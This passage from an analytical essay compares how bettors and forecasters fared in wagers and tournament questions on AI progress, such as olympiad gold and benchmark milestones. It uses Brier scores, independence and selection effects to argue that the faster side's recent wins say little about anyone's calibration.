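| Tomás B. v. Barnett and Besiroglu, list of milestones | 2022 | January 2026 | 50% | Faster | 5 months early |
| Helm-Burger v. Barnett and Besiroglu, same list | 2022 | January 2030 | 75% | Faster | 4½ years early |
| Yudkowsky v. Christiano, olympiad gold | 2022 | 2025 contest | No stakes (forecasts of 16% and 8%) | Faster | At the last of four contests |
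| Schwartz v. Litt, Riemann hypothesis | 2024 | End of 2026 | 50% | Faster | 41 days early |

Several bets are not counted here because nobody has formally settled them. Caplan's exam bet, Litt's bet on research papers and azsantosk's olympiad bet against Michael Vassar all look likely to go to the side that expected faster progress. Caplan and Litt have not conceded, and there seems to be no public record of a concession or payment in the olympiad bet. Abramovitch's bet against an AI market crash is effectively over, but it was about revenue, so neither man was betting on faster or slower AI progress.

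Every bet from before 2020 was about a board game, and no later bet was, so we can't tell whether the side that expected slower progress won the early bets because it understood games or because AI progressed slowly in those decades. No bet about robots, cars or the economy has ended yet. AI had apparently not reached either of the two physical milestones on Barnett and Besiroglu's list by the first deadline.

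Small differences in timing decided most of the recent bets. If every deadline since 2022 had come six months earlier, Schwartz would have lost. So would Yudkowsky, because the 2025 contest would have been too late. Tomás B. would have lacked a second undisputed milestone, since the olympiad results came in July. Alexander would have had to rely on a reader who said that a Google model had passed in September 2024 but had not posted the pictures and could not remember all the details. Only Helm-Burger would have been safe. In the Go bet, Cook needed about 13 more months to win.

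The time between the deadline and the milestone is therefore more informative than who won. By that measure, McCarthy made the largest error, followed by the losing side in Levy's second chess bet. Among the bets since 2022, Barnett and Besiroglu's 2030 bet missed by the most, although they needed only a 25% chance of winning to justify making it.

Neither run of wins is long enough to rule out luck. If all five early bets were coin tosses, the slower side would win at least four 19% of the time. Among the later bets, Helm-Burger was certain to win if Tomás B. did, because they bet on the same list and Helm-Burger had four more years. That leaves three separate even-odds bets for money, and the faster side would win all three by chance one time in eight.

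### Scoring the stated probabilities

We need a probability to calculate a Brier or log score, but a bet's odds give only an upper or lower limit on the bettor's probability. A few bettors did publish their probabilities. The table also includes a Metaculus forecast about the image bet.

| Forecast | Probability | Did it happen? | Brier score | Log score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky: olympiad gold by 2025 | 16% | Yes | 0.71 | −1.83 |
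| Christiano: olympiad gold by 2025 | 8% | Yes | 0.85 | −2.53 |
| Christiano: AI solves the hardest olympiad problem by 2025 | 4% | No | 0.002 | −0.04 |
| Barnett, June 2022: two of the seven milestones by 2026 | 50% | Yes | 0.25 | −0.69 |
| Barnett, June 2022: two of the seven milestones by 2030 | 75% | Yes | 0.06 | −0.29 |
| Metaculus: an image generator satisfies Chen by the end of 2023 | 90% | No | 0.81 | −2.30 |

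Barnett lost both of his bets, yet his scores are respectable. He gave the probabilities behind those scores after Google's Minerva result had made him less confident, so they are not the ones he held when he offered the bets. But he wrote that he had never had "a very high credence on winning". The list of winners doesn't show that he judged his own chances fairly well, even though he misjudged the benchmarks.

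Yudkowsky and Christiano both scored worse on the gold medal than a 50% forecast, which would have scored 0.25. Copying Manifold's price soon after Christiano's post, when it was between 40% and 58%, would have scored between 0.36 and 0.18. Christiano's average improves to 0.42 if we include the hardest problem, for which Yudkowsky gave no figure. Christiano also suggested "maybe 20%" for a bronze or silver medal. It is unclear how to score that forecast, because Google's silver-level system of 2024 took far longer than the contest allows.

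Yudkowsky gave the gold medal twice the probability that Christiano did, so the result favors his forecast by a likelihood ratio of 2 to 1. We can't apply that ratio to the men's theories without knowing what each theory implied about the olympiad. Neither man derived his probability from his theory, and Christiano based his on old exams.

Suppose a reader is evenly split between Yudkowsky's sudden takeoff and Christiano's gradual one. The gold result should raise her confidence in sudden takeoff to 67% if the theories really implied a 16% and an 8% chance of gold, respectively, but only to 52% if they implied 11% and 10%. A commenter on *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* thought a gold should make people trust Yudkowsky about 1.05 times as much, which would take her to 51%. In the same discussion, Christiano doubted that such bets often falsify a worldview and thought they usually leave it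 "modestly undermined". I think the commenter's figure is closer to right than a doubling, since two people with the same theory could easily have disagreed by a factor of two about the chance of gold.

### Why ten bets are not enough

Calibration is a property of one person's forecasts, and nobody has made enough of these bets to measure it. Levy has the longest record in the table, with four bets. Caplan has made many more, but mostly on other subjects. Pooling the bets of everyone who took the faster side doesn't solve the problem, because McCarthy's overconfidence in 1968 isn't evidence about Tomás B.'s calibration.

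Even ten bets by one person would prove little. Someone who expects to win 70% of his bets, but has a 50% chance of winning each, would still win at least seven out of ten about 17% of the time. Estimating his success rate to within ten percentage points would take around 100 independent bets.

The recent results are far from independent. One gold medal decided Yudkowsky's bet and supplied the second milestone on Barnett and Besiroglu's list. Most of the other results also depended on rapid improvement in large AI models. If *n* results have an average correlation of *r* with each other, they carry about as much information as

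*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

independent ones. With five bets and a correlation of 0.5, that is 5/3, or fewer than two.

People also choose which milestones to bet on. They rarely pick ones that both sides expect or both think absurd, so the table contains mainly milestones that looked uncertain to somebody at the time. If bettors on both sides were equally good, each side would win about half of such bets at even odds, however well they understood everything else. The faster side's five wins show that AI has beaten expectations in a few fields where somebody was willing to bet, not in every field.

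The bettors are a selected group too. Only two people accepted Barnett and Besiroglu's 2022 offer, although many readers of the forum expected AI to progress quickly. One reader was surprised, given how generous the terms turned out to be, and wondered whether people believed what they said about short timelines. Barnett replied that few had noticed how weak some of the benchmarks were.

People also had other good reasons to decline the bets. The warning that prompted the offer put the chance of dangerous AI above 30%, while accepting the bets made sense only for someone who saw at least a 50% or 75% chance of two milestones. One reader pointed out that someone could believe the warning and still reject both bets. Another noted that the 2030 bet offered a 33% profit after nearly eight years, or less than 4% a year if the stake sits idle. The people who accepted were therefore probably more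 confident than most who agreed with the warning. Tomás B. acknowledged this, writing that he should probably take into account that nobody else had accepted the even-odds bet, but that he "foolishly" still thought he would win.

The record can be distorted further because winners have more reason to write about a bet than losers, who may prefer that people forget it. Alexander guarded against this by promising at the start to announce the result on his blog whoever won. Barnett publicized his own loss almost three years before the deadline. But many bets exist only as a few replies on social media, and if both sides lose interest, nobody will add the result to a table like the one above.

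### How early endings favor the faster side

Proponents win a bet as soon as the milestone is reached, but skeptics usually have to wait until the deadline. While some bets are still open, the settled ones will therefore overstate how often proponents win.

Suppose 100 pairs of people make ten-year bets at even odds, each on a different milestone. Half of the milestones will arrive in time, at a steady five a year.

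| Years since the start | Faster side has won | Slower side has won | Still open |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 | 0 | 90 |
| 5 | 25 | 0 | 75 |
| 9 | 45 | 0 | 55 |
| 10 | 50 | 50 | 0 |

After five years, the faster side would have 25 wins and the slower side none, although the two were equally good. If only 20 of the 100 milestones were going to arrive, the faster side would still lead 10 to 0 after five years, but it would have lost 20 to 80 after ten.

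Concessions add to the distortion. Barnett could see steady progress toward his milestones and concede, but someone who bets on a breakthrough can hope for one until the last week. Schwartz would have looked like the loser in early autumn 2026. There are exceptions, such as the market-crash bet, which ended early in favor of the man who bet against a crash.

To avoid this problem, we can count only the bets whose original deadlines have passed. That excludes Helm-Burger's win and, until the last day of 2026, Schwartz's, but the faster side has still won three out of three since 2022. Early endings therefore can't explain the whole pattern. These bets also had short deadlines, which should if anything have helped the slower side. Most of the remaining bets fall due between the end of 2027 and the end of 2033. The slower side has a good chance of winning some of the remaining bets, such as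 those on Level 5 cars and explosive growth.

### The 2022 forecasting tournament

A forecasting tournament avoids some of these problems because everyone answers questions that the organizers chose beforehand. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked 169 superforecasters and experts to forecast threats to humanity. They made predictions about AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics, and tried to persuade one another. By 2025, 38 of the 172 questions had known answers.

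The Forecasting Research Institute's review, *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, gives the average probabilities that the two groups had assigned to four AI results. Barnett and Besiroglu's list also included MATH, olympiad gold and the MMLU benchmark, although they set their own thresholds.

| What happened | Superforecasters | Experts in the field |
|---|---|---|
| The score AI reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
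| The score AI reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| The score AI reached on QuALITY, a test of understanding long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| **Average** | **9.7%** | **24.6%** |

The superforecasters and the experts in the tournament both underestimated AI, the same direction of error as in the recent bets. The superforecasters underestimated it more. If we treat the four results as yes-or-no questions, the superforecasters' average Brier score is 0.82 and the experts' is 0.58.

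The gold medal question allows the most direct comparison with the bettors. Christiano's 8% was almost the same as the experts' 8.6%, so he lost to Yudkowsky with a fairly ordinary expert forecast. The superforecasters' 2.3% gives a Brier score of 0.95, worse than either man's. However, the question asked for the year of the first gold, so it could be resolved by 2025 only if AI had won, which gives it the same bias as a bet that ends early.

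For each of the four results, the experts' probability was two to four times as high as the superforecasters'. Multiplying the four ratios gives about 65 to 1 in the experts' favor, but it would be a mistake to treat the results as independent evidence. If a single cause, such as better language models, produced them all, the true ratio might be closer to 3 to 1.

Superforecasters and experts in the relevant field were almost equally accurate across all the questions with known answers. One reason the experts did no better may be that they expected too much of climate technology. In 2024 a kilogram of hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50. The median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tons that year, compared with forecasts of 0.32 million from superforecasters and 0.60 million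 from experts.

Nearly all the recent bets on AI were about abilities that did advance quickly, so winning them doesn't show whether someone understood AI or just expects all technology to advance quickly. A person with that general optimism would have looked right about AI but wrong about hydrogen.

Individual forecasters also failed to beat two simple methods, one that predicted no change and another that extended the current trend. The institute explains that many questions concerned unlikely events or quantities that change slowly, which suits such methods. The median of participants' forecasts was much more accurate than a typical individual's, but it did not beat extending the trend either. Barnett drew the same lesson from his list of milestones.

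The review found almost no correlation between people's accuracy on these questions and their estimates of the risk of human extinction or other catastrophes by 2100. If accuracy on dozens of short-term questions doesn't show whose long-term fears are most credible, a single question is unlikely to do so. This is another reason not to infer too much about Yudkowsky's or Christiano's larger views from the olympiad bet.

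Superforecasters seem to have kept underestimating AI in mathematics. After the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, their 10% forecast that another Millennium problem would be solved in 2026 has a Brier score of 0.81, though this is again only one event.

More of the tournament's questions will be settled in 2030. In one, superforecasters gave a 1% chance, and experts 9%, that the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by then that AGI exists. The likelihood ratio will favor the experts by 9 to 1 if he does, and the superforecasters by about 1.09 to 1 if he doesn't. As with the olympiad, the forecasters who gave the lower probability can lose much more credit than they can gain.

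### Where the optimists were wrong

The recent bets give a flattering picture of people who expect fast progress, because many of their boldest forecasts never found an opponent. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) had graded five well-known forecasts by September 2026. It counted one hit, the olympiad gold, and four misses:

- Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said in 2016 that AI would be better than radiologists within five years and that people should stop training them.
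- Dario Amodei expected AI to be writing 90% of code in 2025.
- Elon Musk expected AI to be smarter than any human by the end of 2025.
- Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, expected AI agents to join the workforce in 2025.

A score of one out of five is an unfair estimate of the optimists' accuracy, because the site deliberately collects the loudest predictions and uses AI models to check its verdicts. It also credits Yudkowsky with a hit for the gold medal, although he gave it only a 16% chance. Recording a miss if AI had not won would have been just as misleading, because a count of hits and misses can't measure calibration when it ignores the probabilities.

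Hinton's forecast is also hard to score because it made claims about both jobs and ability. The number of US radiologists grew from 30,723 to 36,024 between 2014 and 2023, so he was clearly wrong to suggest that the country would soon need no more of them. But he also predicted that AI would do better than radiologists, and the rise in employment doesn't settle that, because a hospital can hire more radiologists even if a program reads some scans better than they do. The site marks the whole forecast wrong because employment rose, which was the important part for someone deciding whether to train as a radiologist.

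The other three failed predictions also concern work or general intelligence more than performance on a fixed test. The people who made them had commercial reasons to sound optimistic, which may explain part of the difference. Barnett and Besiroglu had no such reason, yet their list divides similarly, with mathematics on one side and robots and cars on the other.

In the discussion under *I bet USD500 on AI winning the IMO gold medal by 2026*, azsantosk wrote that once AI could beat humans at mathematics, people would no longer be better at anything fundamental. A commenter thought AI could become extremely good at mathematics but remain incompetent at most real-world tasks. So far the commenter has been right about tasks involving dishes and roads. But he was thinking of a specialized system like the Go program AlphaGo Zero, and OpenAI won its gold with a language model and mostly general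 methods. The AI that succeeded at mathematics was therefore more capable at other tasks than the commenter expected, but much less capable than azsantosk expected.

Ordinary forecasters were also too optimistic. The Metaculus forecast of 90% for the image bet was wrong by a year or more, and its Brier score is nearly as bad as Christiano's for the gold medal.

The State of AI Report, an annual review of the field, offers a longer and less selective record. Each edition makes roughly ten predictions for the next twelve months, and the next edition grades them. Of 69 predictions from 2018 to 2025, the report graded 33 as correct, 13 as partly correct and 23 as wrong. That is a success rate of 48%, or 57% with half credit for the partly correct ones. Because the report grades its own predictions, the partial successes in particular deserve some caution.

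Whether 48% is good depends on how confident the authors were. Their calibration was excellent if they gave each prediction about a 50% chance, but they were severely overconfident if they gave each one 90%. Still, people who follow AI closely for a living chose these one-year predictions themselves, and fewer than half came fully true. This makes it hard to believe that the faster side's recent winning streak reflects a general ability to predict what AI will do next.
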